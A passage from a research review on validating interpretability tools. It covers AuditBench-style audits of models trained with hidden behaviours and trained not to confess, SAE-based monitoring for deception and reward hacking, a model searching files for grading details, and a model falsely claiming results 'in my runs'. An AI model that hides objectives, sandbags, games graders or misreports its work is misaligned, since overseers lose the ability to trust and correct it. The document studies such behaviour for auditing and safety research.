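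Better reconstruction did not reliably come with better results on other metrics. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together, were best on five of the eight metrics, but a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected them because they were slightly worse at it.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) then tested the metrics and found serious faults in two of the five that favoured Matryoshka SAEs. One faulty metric checks whether removing a few features stops a classifier from confusing profession with gender. In some settings, scores on both metrics fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

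Chanin also trained four similar versions of a Matryoshka SAE three times each, with different random seeds. On several metrics, a different version scored best with each seed. Only seven of the 34 scores differed reliably between versions, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Researchers comparing similar SAEs must therefore choose between reconstruction scores, which are precise but may not matter, and more relevant scores that are mostly noise. A precise score also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the true features. On artificial data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them.

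### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

An auditing exercise is closer to the work that safety researchers hope to do. Someone trains a model to behave badly in a particular way, and investigators who haven't been told what the behavior is try to identify it. In a 2025 exercise, Marks and others gave four teams a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. Three teams discovered the objective. SAEs had seemed valuable for this task, but Marks later wrote that searching the training data by meaning had turned out to be a good alternative.

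Human teams are hard to recruit and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They trained a language model to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, using either conversations that showed the behaviour or documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, also in two ways, for a total of 56 models.

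The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times per tool and made ten guesses each time. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, with automatically varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with varied prompts | 53.2% |
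| Writing the start of the model's answer, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three, without varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. On average, the five tools that do raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but lowered it on models given the stronger training against confession. SAEs gave little benefit for any group, though they helped with some individual models. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's score from 1 successful run in 16 to 8, but two of the prompting tools reached 15.

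Sheshadri and colleagues also describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool produces good evidence but the agent still reaches the wrong conclusion. The agent never used plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty, for instance, often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. In other cases the agent failed to form the right hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the tests. The SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code.

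A tool can therefore fail a usefulness test because of its user. The agent here was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger investigator might have used the SAE's evidence better. But the presence of evidence that someone could notice isn't enough to show that a tool helps investigators.

### The elicitation confounder

If an investigator uses an SAE to discover that a model flatters its users, this is evidence that the SAE is useful only if the investigator couldn't have learned the same thing by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder, and their Pando benchmark controls what a model will reveal about itself. In AuditBench, models often readily revealed their behavior before their extra training, so any tool might have seemed to work on them.

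Zhong and colleagues proved a limit on how much a tool can add:

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(½ × I)

Accuracy is how often someone correctly predicts the model's answer to a new input. I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about that answer when the investigator already knows the new input, the model's earlier answers and its explanation of them. A tool that adds 0.02 nats can raise the best possible accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, and one that adds nothing can't raise it.

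The limit applies to an ideal investigator who uses everything available. A real one might benefit from a tool that adds no information, because it draws attention to something they had overlooked. AuditBench shows that investigators also sometimes fail to use the information a tool adds. A fair experiment therefore needs a comparison group that can question the model just as much but doesn't have the tool. Questioning alone is not always enough. In a separate exercise in 2025, people who could only question the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

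### What a benchmark rewards

Authors may do well on a benchmark without learning much about models. In AuditBench, having a model continue raw text was especially effective on models trained on documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues note that this matches how they trained those models. A tool that recovers traces of planted training material may be much less useful for finding a fault that nobody planted.

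Benchmark designers can also favour their own methods without meaning to. Two of the three best methods for finding triggers were new ones from Casper and colleagues, and the best steering method in AxBench, apart from the fine-tuning baselines, came from Wu and colleagues. Both groups may have designed good methods because they had studied the problem closely, but results from other groups would be more convincing.

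Marks mainly objected that researchers chose tasks where interpretability had little chance of helping. Marks would prefer problems where nobody can collect data that isolates the unwanted behaviour. For example, if every doctor in the training data is a man and every nurse a woman, ordinary training can't teach a classifier to ignore gender, but a researcher who can recognise the gender features could remove them by hand. Marks and others had done this with SAE features, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this to mean that the task was easier than expected, and still thinks the approach could help where no such shortcut exists. Another researcher in the discussion doubted that such cases would arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

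### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why the Google DeepMind team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. In the pragmatic approach, researchers start with a safety goal and choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should reflect progress towards the goal. They then use whatever method works best. Nanda's example was Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being tested. In that work, simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

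The ambitious camp still wants a complete account of how a model works. Marks notes that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", which requires exhaustive and highly accurate explanations. An account of half a model could miss a dangerous mechanism in the other half. Orgad and colleagues favour practical tests, but they raise a similar concern when they ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model is incapable of deception without understanding how it makes decisions.

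The two camps disagree about whether a method that fails today could still prove useful later. If explanations become valuable only when they are nearly complete, a method could do worse than prompting for years and still eventually succeed. Smith and colleagues assumed instead that a method which will eventually serve ambitious goals should already make something new possible. Marks agrees that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate versions should be useful already. This assumption seems sensible for debugging, where a partial explanation can suggest what to check, but less convincing for proving that something is absent. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls for measurable gains on real tasks, but considers it reasonable to pursue a more ambitious version of SAEs if someone has a promising direction.

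Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives a broader defense of understanding, arguing that engineers need theories, just as structural engineers need models of wind, and that nobody can tell in advance which theories will prove useful. For example, a reviewer who demanded an immediate use would have rejected the discovery of induction heads, which solved no practical problem at the time but later helped researchers design new kinds of language model.

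But Potts finds no comparable success in AI safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step involved analysing circuits or features. To judge whether a model was safe to release, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

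## Did these standards shape which safety tools were built?

Potts's account of GPT-4o suggests that OpenAI could manage without interpretability tools in 2025. This may be because researchers had spent years building the tools that were easiest to publish. Orgad and colleagues blame venues for rewarding only new methods. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and others, which found that when researchers cite interpretability papers, they usually do not credit them with changing how people train, design or evaluate models.

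But undemanding reviewers and little-used tools could exist side by side without one causing the other.

### What would show that reviewers had an influence?

The ideal test would be for a conference to require a practical comparison from a random half of its interpretability authors, and for someone to track what both groups built next. Without such an experiment, the evidence has to come from four weaker sources.

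One source of evidence is timing, since a standard can't have caused a trend that began before it. Researchers' stated reasons for choosing a method also help, although few would write that they chose it because it was easy to publish. A third source is self-published work. If a tool spread just as fast on blogs, without peer review, reviewers were probably not the main cause. A fourth is the set of tools that AI companies use to check their own models before release, when the aim is not to get a paper accepted.

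Standards can also affect what researchers build even when reviewers don't enforce them. For example, a published experiment may persuade researchers that some kind of evidence is weak, and they may then build something different.

### Saliency maps

Reviewers seem to have required little evidence for saliency methods in the years when these multiplied, since Nauta and colleagues found many papers with only anecdotal evidence. An author could change how gradients were computed, show that the new maps looked cleaner, and publish. Many different methods stayed in use. Of the 34 people whom Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 24 had used feature attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, and they named 16 different techniques.

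Low standards may explain why there were so many methods, but not why so many of them produced saliency maps. NLP researchers also lacked ground truth, yet according to Saphra and Wiegreffe they worked mainly with probes, single neurons and attention maps, which show the words a model draws information from. Saliency maps were more likely common because machine learning then centred on images. At ICML in 2020, over three times as many papers cited the leading computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

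Researchers kept working on saliency maps after stricter tests appeared. Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation checks in 2018, but 18 per cent of the interpretability papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues collected from 2023 and 2024 were still about feature attribution or saliency. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people about why they had chosen a method. Eighteen said it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 said it was popular, and only ten said it had rigorous research behind it.

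### Circuits

Researchers developed circuit analysis mostly outside conference peer review. Early work appeared in Distill, and Anthropic then published its first analysis of transformers on its own website in 2021, followed by its work on induction heads in 2022. Circuit analysis reached the large conferences in 2023, in papers such as Wang et al.'s on GPT-2.

A peer-reviewed paper may still have encouraged research on circuits. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the paper by Adebayo and colleagues among the reasons for scepticism about saliency maps, and Olah used the word "mechanistic" to distinguish the new work from those maps. If that scepticism drew people to circuits, published criticism influenced the field more than reviewers' decisions did. But Olah was explaining his choice of word, and Barez and colleagues trace the circuits programme to feature visualisations that Olah and others published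 in 2017, before Adebayo and colleagues published their checks.

Anthropic's team still publishes much of its work this way. In the May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, the researchers ask readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, and say they will probably never write a paper about some of them. So much of the literature now lacks peer review that Barez and colleagues colour-code their overview of methods to separate unreviewed work from formally published work.

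### Sparse autoencoders

Anthropic also drove the rush into SAEs more than conferences did. It posted promising results on its website in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. The follow-ups include papers by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and a tweet announcing free SAEs for every layer of a Llama model.

Researchers could easily score SAEs on reconstruction, sparsity and the quality of the features' descriptions. A paper's main result could be a plot of reconstruction against the number of active features, showing that a new SAE did better than an old one. Concept-based explanations, a category that includes SAEs, were the most common topic in the 2023 and 2024 conference papers, at 31 per cent.

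Reviewers' willingness to accept these scores did not start the work on SAEs. Anyone who trains an SAE has to trade reconstruction against sparsity, so they already have two of the three numbers, whether they plan to submit a paper or write a blog post. The scores probably helped keep the work going, since they made small improvements visible.

There is better evidence that a standard influenced the move away from SAEs. In their 2025 post on detecting harmful requests, Smith and colleagues said they would give SAE research lower priority, partly because of their own results on practical tasks. The timing fits the stated reason. But the team chose the test itself and published the results on a blog, so no reviewer was involved.

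Other groups carried on. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June, researchers described SAEs as "a valuable tool" and presented a new variety.

### Probes and auditing tools

Probes are much older than the comparisons that now favour them. Barez and colleagues place the heyday of probing between 2016 and 2019. In 2024, before AxBench and the Google DeepMind post, Saphra and Wiegreffe reported that mechanistic researchers were already concentrating on linear probes and SAEs. The 2025 comparisons therefore did not bring probes back, though they gave people a better reason to choose a probe over an SAE.

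Auditing tools are more closely connected to task comparisons because their developers have a task in mind from the start. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is built from two copies of a language model. The first copy turns an activation into a passage of text, and the second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, but it does not directly reward text for being readable or true.

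Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on a practical task as well as on reconstruction, which could easily have become another easy score to publish on. They gave NLAs to AI agents that had to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. The researchers published the work on Anthropic's website, where no reviewer could have required the comparison with baselines.

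Three of them then worked on *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), which used an AI agent to find surprising behaviour by language models and to test explanations of it by editing the prompts. Other agents were asked to predict the results of these experiments, and those with tools for reading activations did no better than those that had only read the transcript. The work appeared on an Anthropic blog, so a company's researchers can evidently hold their own tools to a demanding standard, though they also decide which results to post.

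### What developers used on released models

Developers usually release a new model with a system card that describes how they tested it. In 2025 Anthropic examined Claude's activations during a safety audit, which Orgad and colleagues count as a concrete and validated use of interpretability. Anthropic's 2026 system cards list several tools.

| Tool | What it provides | Where it first appeared | Models examined in 2026 |
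|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | Labelled features active at each point in a text | Anthropic's site, 2023; ICLR, 2024 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Attribution graphs | A map of how features influence one another and the output | Anthropic's site, 2025 | Opus 4.6 |
| Persona vectors | Directions for personality traits | Preprint, 2025 | Mythos Preview |
| Emotion vectors | Directions for emotions, derived from stories | Anthropic's site, 2026 | Mythos Preview |
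| Activation verbalisers and NLAs | A description of an activation in words | System card, February 2026; full method on Anthropic's site, May 2026 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 |

Only SAEs have a conference paper among these first appearances. The clearest case is the last row, where reviewers could not have influenced Anthropic's decision to use its verbaliser because nobody had yet described the tool in full. Anthropic tried it on Claude Opus 4.6 in February, under the name "activation oracle", after other researchers had described a related method in a preprint. Anthropic used it again on Claude Mythos Preview in April and promised to explain the training procedure later. The explanation came out in May.

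The April card also shows what evidence satisfied Anthropic. To monitor training, the company chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating). It recorded each feature's highest activation in each sampled transcript and flagged transcripts where that value was in the top 1 per cent relative to a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer's files for information about how its work would be graded.

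The card illustrates the feature with the texts that activate it most, the same kind of evidence as the nine dog photographs. This may be enough for a monitor, because someone reads the transcript afterwards and can see the search there. It is weaker support for a claim about what the model was thinking.

The team sometimes gathered more evidence for such statements. It found that the activation of vectors for positive emotions rose before destructive actions, and that steering with these vectors made the actions more likely. Features related to wrongdoing encouraged the behaviour in some contexts and inhibited it in others. The team also warned that verbalisers can invent details, but said it would consider a concept well established if the descriptions mentioned it repeatedly, especially at several points in the text. A reviewer might object that a biased verbaliser would repeat the same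 mistake at every point.

By September, an AI investigator was using an NLA to look for places where a model's activations differed from what it wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a model that could not run code but reported that its new game strategy won "in my runs". The NLA's text described the result as invented. Anyone reading the transcript could have caught the false report. The NLA added evidence that the model had registered the falsehood. That evidence helps distinguish a lie from a mistake, but it is much harder to check than the false report.

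These readings now contribute to public claims about safety. In June, Anthropic cited interpretability analyses when it wrote that Mythos 5 was aware its reckless actions were transgressive. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post about the later Mythos 5.2, notes that 43 per cent of audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested. An AI judge and an investigator with interpretability tools produced the scores. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, a point a good conference reviewer might have raised before publication.

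One company's cards cannot represent the whole industry. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes alignment as the main way to prevent misbehaviour and monitoring as a further layer of protection. Even at Anthropic, the NLA investigator worked on transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged.

### Failures that no dataset contains

Casper and colleagues argue that few interpretability tools have found unknown bugs partly because most analyse a model on a particular dataset. Users can then study only features they can sample in advance. For example, saliency maps and lists of top-activating images cannot reveal a fault that none of the user's images triggers.

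The usual standards gave researchers little reason to build tools that find unfamiliar failures. A method can get an excellent faithfulness score, or help people predict a model's outputs, using only photographs from the usual test set. To show that a method finds unfamiliar failures, researchers would first have to plant some, as Casper and colleagues did. But such tools are also harder to build, and the nine that Casper and colleagues tested did poorly, so researchers might have neglected the problem under any standard.

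Anthropic's tools still depend on existing transcripts. AI investigators that test behaviour now do the searching for new situations. They can invent circumstances that nobody has recorded, and they do not need an explanation of the model to do so. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had two such investigators work through about 2,100 starting instructions, which produced about 4,100 investigations in total.

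### The return to single neurons

Researchers adopted SAEs on the assumption that single neurons are too muddled to interpret. Arora and colleagues questioned this assumption at ICML in 2026. They reported being the first to show that one large class of neurons can describe a model as sparsely as SAE features do, and they then traced circuits through the neurons themselves.

The assumption had been tested to some extent. By 2020, researchers in both computer vision and NLP had found neurons that responded to unrelated concepts. Their findings showed that the problem existed, but not that SAEs solved it better than a more careful use of neurons would. Arora and colleagues first posted their comparison in January 2026, more than two years after the rush into SAEs began. By then, Mueller and colleagues had found that SAE features were mostly no better than neurons for locating variables.

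Reviewers could reasonably have asked for this baseline in 2024, since it needs no new labels and NLP researchers had been studying single neurons for years. Perhaps the reward for novelty discouraged authors from running it, because a paper reporting that ordinary neurons work well may not contain a new method. But researchers who published on their own sites did not face that pressure, and if Arora and colleagues were the first to report this result, those researchers had not reported it either.

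### Money, access and fashion

Funding explains the growth of mechanistic interpretability at least as well as reviewing does. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned partly with catastrophic risks, have given millions of dollars in grants for this research. Since 2021, the MATS training programme has also brought in many people from outside machine learning. The money and the recruits arrived while much of the work was still being published on blogs.

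Fashion then spread the work further. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, students wanted to do mechanistic interpretability, and established NLP researchers began calling their own research "mechanistic" to show that they were part of the conversation. Saphra and Wiegreffe work in the field and their account is informed, but they did not measure these trends. Their account fits the way a single report from Anthropic could redirect so many people to SAEs.

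Access to models affected who could build what. Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and companies keep those of their most powerful models private. Academics could study GPT-2, but only Anthropic's staff and partners could try a verbaliser on an unreleased Claude. Anthropic's priorities therefore decided which tools were used in its safety assessments. Academics' choices depended more on what others had made convenient. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, added Google DeepMind's second large public collection of SAEs in January 2026, months after the DeepMind team had made SAE research a lower priority. Easy access to ready-made SAEs gave people a reason to keep using them regardless of benchmark results.

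Reviewers probably had the most influence on how many similar methods the field produced. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed papers that reviewers had accepted. Most offered a new method, but few formally defined what it was supposed to achieve. Stricter reviewers might have turned some of that effort towards baselines and practical tests. There is much less reason to think they would have changed the field's direction, because circuits, the rush into SAEs and most of the tools in Anthropic's system cards started outside peer review.

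## How do medicine and psychology validate measurements without a true answer?

People who judge an interpretability tool, including reviewers and the company that built it, have no true answer to compare its results with. Medicine and psychology have the same problem, and both have developed formal methods for it. Doctors need to know how accurate a diagnostic test is even when every other test also makes mistakes. Walter and Irwig cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating such tests used no well-defined gold standard, a reference test accepted as correct. Psychologists measure traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly.

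### Two imperfect tests in two populations

A test's sensitivity is the share of ill people who test positive, and its specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. The easiest way to estimate these for a new test is to treat an older test as correct. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) points out that this attributes the old test's errors to the new one. It proposes giving both tests to everyone in two populations with different rates of the disease.

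Each person gets one of four combinations of results from the two tests. Because the number of people tested in each population is fixed, each population gives three independent counts, so two populations give six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence (the share of people who are ill) in each population. A single population would give only three counts for five unknowns.

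Suppose researchers give tests A and B to 1,000 hospital patients and 1,000 residents of a town. These numbers are invented:

| | Both positive | Only A positive | Only B positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 434 | 146 | 66 | 354 |
| Town | 148 | 112 | 52 | 688 |

Of the 500 hospital patients who tested negative on B, 354 also tested negative on A. If the researchers assumed that B was always right, they would estimate A's specificity at only 71 per cent.

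Hui and Walter's method instead uses an equation for each count. For the people who test positive on both, it is

share positive on both = p × Se(A) × Se(B) + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp(A)) × (1 − Sp(B)),

where p is the prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. The first part counts ill people whom both tests catch, and the second counts healthy people on whom both tests happen to be wrong.

Solving all six equations gives A a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 per cent, and B a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. The prevalence is 60 per cent in the hospital and 20 per cent in the town. In the hospital, 600 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 432 ill people and 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2 healthy people test positive on both, for a total of 434. Of the 146 people who looked like A's false alarms, 108 were ill people whom B had missed.

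The equations have a second solution, in which "ill" and "healthy" swap places and both tests are nearly always wrong. Researchers discard it by assuming that the standard test is better than guessing.

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4 and 3.1 per cent of cases. Other researchers had given the same tests to 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by bacterial culture, and the tests missed 3.0 and 3.3 per cent of them. The close match supports the method, but the comparison doesn't test its estimates of false alarms.

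### When both tests make the same mistake

The method assumes that each test is equally accurate in both populations and that the tests' errors are independent once disease status is known. If test A misses an ill person, test B must be no more likely to miss that person than any other ill person. Hui and Walter thought independence was a reasonable assumption for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, though their own example used two skin tests.

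In the invented example, suppose that a fifth of ill people have an early infection that neither test can detect, so their test results look like those of healthy people. The hospital really has 750 ill patients, 150 of them with early infections, and the town has 250, 50 of them with early infections. This produces exactly the same table, so the method still estimates A's sensitivity at 90 per cent and B's at 80. The true figures are 74 and 65, and nothing in the counts would reveal the mistake. In the extreme case, two tests that always agreed would both appear perfect.

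Adding tests does not always solve this. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* describes a design in which three tests on one population give seven counts for seven unknowns, but the design still assumes that the tests are independent. Some researchers add terms for dependence to the model, as *Comparative analysis of tuberculin and defined antigen skin tests* did for tuberculosis in buffaloes. Others defend the assumptions with knowledge from outside the data. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests*, on an infection of cattle and buffaloes, defends independence between two of its tests by arguing that they measure different biological processes. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests* defends the assumption that accuracy was equal in two groups of livestock by noting that the groups were largely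 of the same breeds and that the laboratories followed common protocols.

An interpretability paper could use the method to rate two ways of checking neurons' labels, treating the labels as patients and a wrong label as an illness. This would require two sets of labels, one with more mistakes than the other, and a reason to think that the checks fail for different causes. A person and a language model who both look at the nine top photographs would accept "dog" for a neuron that responds to fur. An experiment that edits the fur out of photographs of dogs would be a better second check, since it would not share that error.

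Researchers have begun to use such methods on AI classifiers and judges. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) divided data on breast tumours into two groups and applied Hui and Walter's method without using the true diagnoses. For one classifier, it estimated error rates of 10.1 and 45.3 per cent; the true rates were 13.2 and 45.1 per cent.

Independence is harder to defend when the judges are language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared a panel of nine with a simulated panel whose members made similar errors independently, after accounting for differences in item difficulty. The nine were worth about two independent votes. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) points out that language models share training data and alignment procedures, so their errors may depend on one another in any way. Without assuming independence, it calculates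 a range for each unknown instead of a single value.

Asking one model repeatedly does not replace a second test. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) includes a small model that accepted 88 per cent of right answers but also 79 per cent of wrong ones, so a majority vote over repeated runs would usually approve a wrong answer.

The assumption of equal accuracy can also fail. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that an AI judge's error rates can depend on the records it reads, so researchers cannot generally measure them on one AI agent and apply them to another. Likewise, a check may catch mistakes in careless labels but miss them in plausible ones.

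### Construct validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) considers traits for which no single outside measure is good enough to serve as the answer. It calls a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, a construct. To show that a test measures a construct, a researcher needs a theory of how it relates to other constructs and to what can be observed. The paper calls this system of laws a nomological network. The researcher uses it to predict what the test scores should and should not correlate with, then tests those predictions.

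Suppose students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety now looks like the better interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl add that researchers can adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is correct.

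People must share a theory of what a test measures before they can agree on whether it is valid. In one of their examples, a psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault, while a colleague includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the colleague that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the psychologist that it does not. Reviewers of the dog-detector paper could disagree in the same way. If ablating the neuron changes nothing, a reviewer who takes "dog detector" to mean "responds to dogs" can still accept the claim, while one who takes it to mean "the network uses this to recognise dogs" must reject it.

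Cronbach and Meehl would want researchers who call a neuron a dog detector to define "detector" and test several different predictions that follow from the definition, for example that the neuron will respond to cartoon dogs but not to fur coats.

They also recognized that a poor measure can lead to a better one. People first judged temperature by touch, and took early thermometers seriously because they roughly agreed with touch. People came to trust thermometers more than touch because thermometers were more consistent, revealed regularities such as stable melting points, and eventually fitted a theory of heat. Human ratings of neuron labels could play the role of touch, in which case agreement with them would be only the first step in validating an automated score.

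### Different methods, different traits

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned part of this into a table of correlations. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and calculate the correlation between every pair of measures. The table below shows part of a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another and took a word-association test. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is with itself.

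| | Courtesy, peers | Honesty, peers | Courtesy, words | Honesty, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, peers | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, peers | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, words | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, words | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

If the measures were valid, the two measures of courtesy would correlate strongly, as would the two measures of honesty, but the correlations are only 0.13 and 0.12. They should also be higher than the correlations between different traits, but children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlate at 0.74. The children probably formed a general opinion of each classmate and used it for both ratings. The word-association measure of courtesy also correlates slightly more with rated honesty (0.14) than with rated courtesy (0.13).

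Anyone who saw only the peer ratings would have found reliable scores and strong correlations. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. They found that most published tables of this kind looked bad. Schimmack writes in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that psychology still does not consistently meet its own standard, that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

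### Do interpretability scores agree?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) applied reliability checks from psychology to faithfulness scores. It compared four saliency methods and an edge detector on one small image classifier. The first score was computed by deleting the most important pixels first, and the second by deleting the least important first. The two scores ranked the methods in opposite orders, and the edge detector was among the best on the second. A third score, computed by altering pixels one at a time, had correlations of 0.00 to 0.34 with the first. Versions of the first score that differed only in the colour that replaced the pixels had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. The scores therefore agreed more because they shared a procedure than because they measured the same quality. The paper presents these results as an illustration.

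*Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) scored 100 neurons and 100 SAE features from a small language model for faithfulness and for readability, meaning how easily people can understand them. It discarded four scoring methods as unreliable, including one that used a language model to guess activations, and built a full matrix from the rest.

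The remaining faithfulness scores correlated at about 0.5 with one another and at 0.0 to 0.3 with readability. This is roughly the pattern Campbell and Fiske wanted, and it supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate qualities. But the scores agreed more when they altered activations in the same way or measured the change in output in the same way. All of the faithfulness scores also worked by altering activations, so even the 0.5 correlation may be partly due to this shared method.

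A score must give consistent results when repeated before its agreement with other measures can mean much. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested four automated scores for SAE features by drawing new example texts. A feature's simulation score in one draw gave essentially no information about its score in another. For three of the four scores, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores stayed fairly stable, so a paper reporting only averages would hide the problem.

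Other work compares several methods on each feature. *DECODE* (2026) collects descriptions from three explainers, scores each in three ways, and counts a phrase as genuine convergence when several explainers produce it. It draws examples from four levels of activation instead of only the top, which is an improvement. But two of the explainers are GPT and Gemini models, and language models may share errors. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared ways of ranking SAE features by importance. Two gradient-based methods agreed strongly with each other and moderately with SHAP, a method that divides credit among features, while a probe's ranking agreed with none of them. The agreement between the two gradient-based methods is weak evidence that they are valid, because methods that both rely on gradients can make the same errors.

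### Measuring one thing and not another

A probe can predict the right labels and still measure a mixture. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the example of restaurant reviews in which opinions of the service and the food tend to go together. Let service and food each be 1 if the reviewer liked them and 0 otherwise, and compare two scores:

score 1 = service

score 2 = service + 0.5 × food

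Score 2 is 0 or 0.5 when the service was bad and 1 or 1.5 when it was good. A cut-off of 0.75 therefore identifies good service perfectly, although the score also depends on the food. Researchers cannot tell the two scores apart by their accuracy. They have to hold the opinion of the service fixed, vary the opinion of the food, and check whether the score changes.

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies a similar test to steering. It uses the same score to compare the effect of a direction meant to promote one ethical framework with that of the matching direction for a rival framework, and finds the two interchangeable. A paper that tested only the first direction could have reported successful steering towards that particular framework.

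Studies that give language models personality tests show how easily a matrix can have too few kinds of methods or too little data. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used Campbell and Fiske's matrix to compare two questionnaires. Because these are similar methods, their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared a new questionnaire with an established one. None of its 25 correlations was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, partly because it had only 25 models. Interpretability researchers can avoid such a small sample by testing hundreds of features.

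### Where a network differs from a patient

People remember the last test they took, and doctors cannot infect a patient to see whether a test turns positive, but an interpretability researcher can run identical copies of a network as often as they like, change a single word of the input, or remove a component. Cronbach and Meehl thought that retesting people after an experimental change was more powerful than retesting them later without one. Psychologists can seldom make drastic changes, but such experiments are routine in interpretability. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that an SAE feature can point in the right direction without becoming active on a given input, and that only an intervention can separate the two claims. Offering only correlations is therefore harder to justify in interpretability than in psychology.

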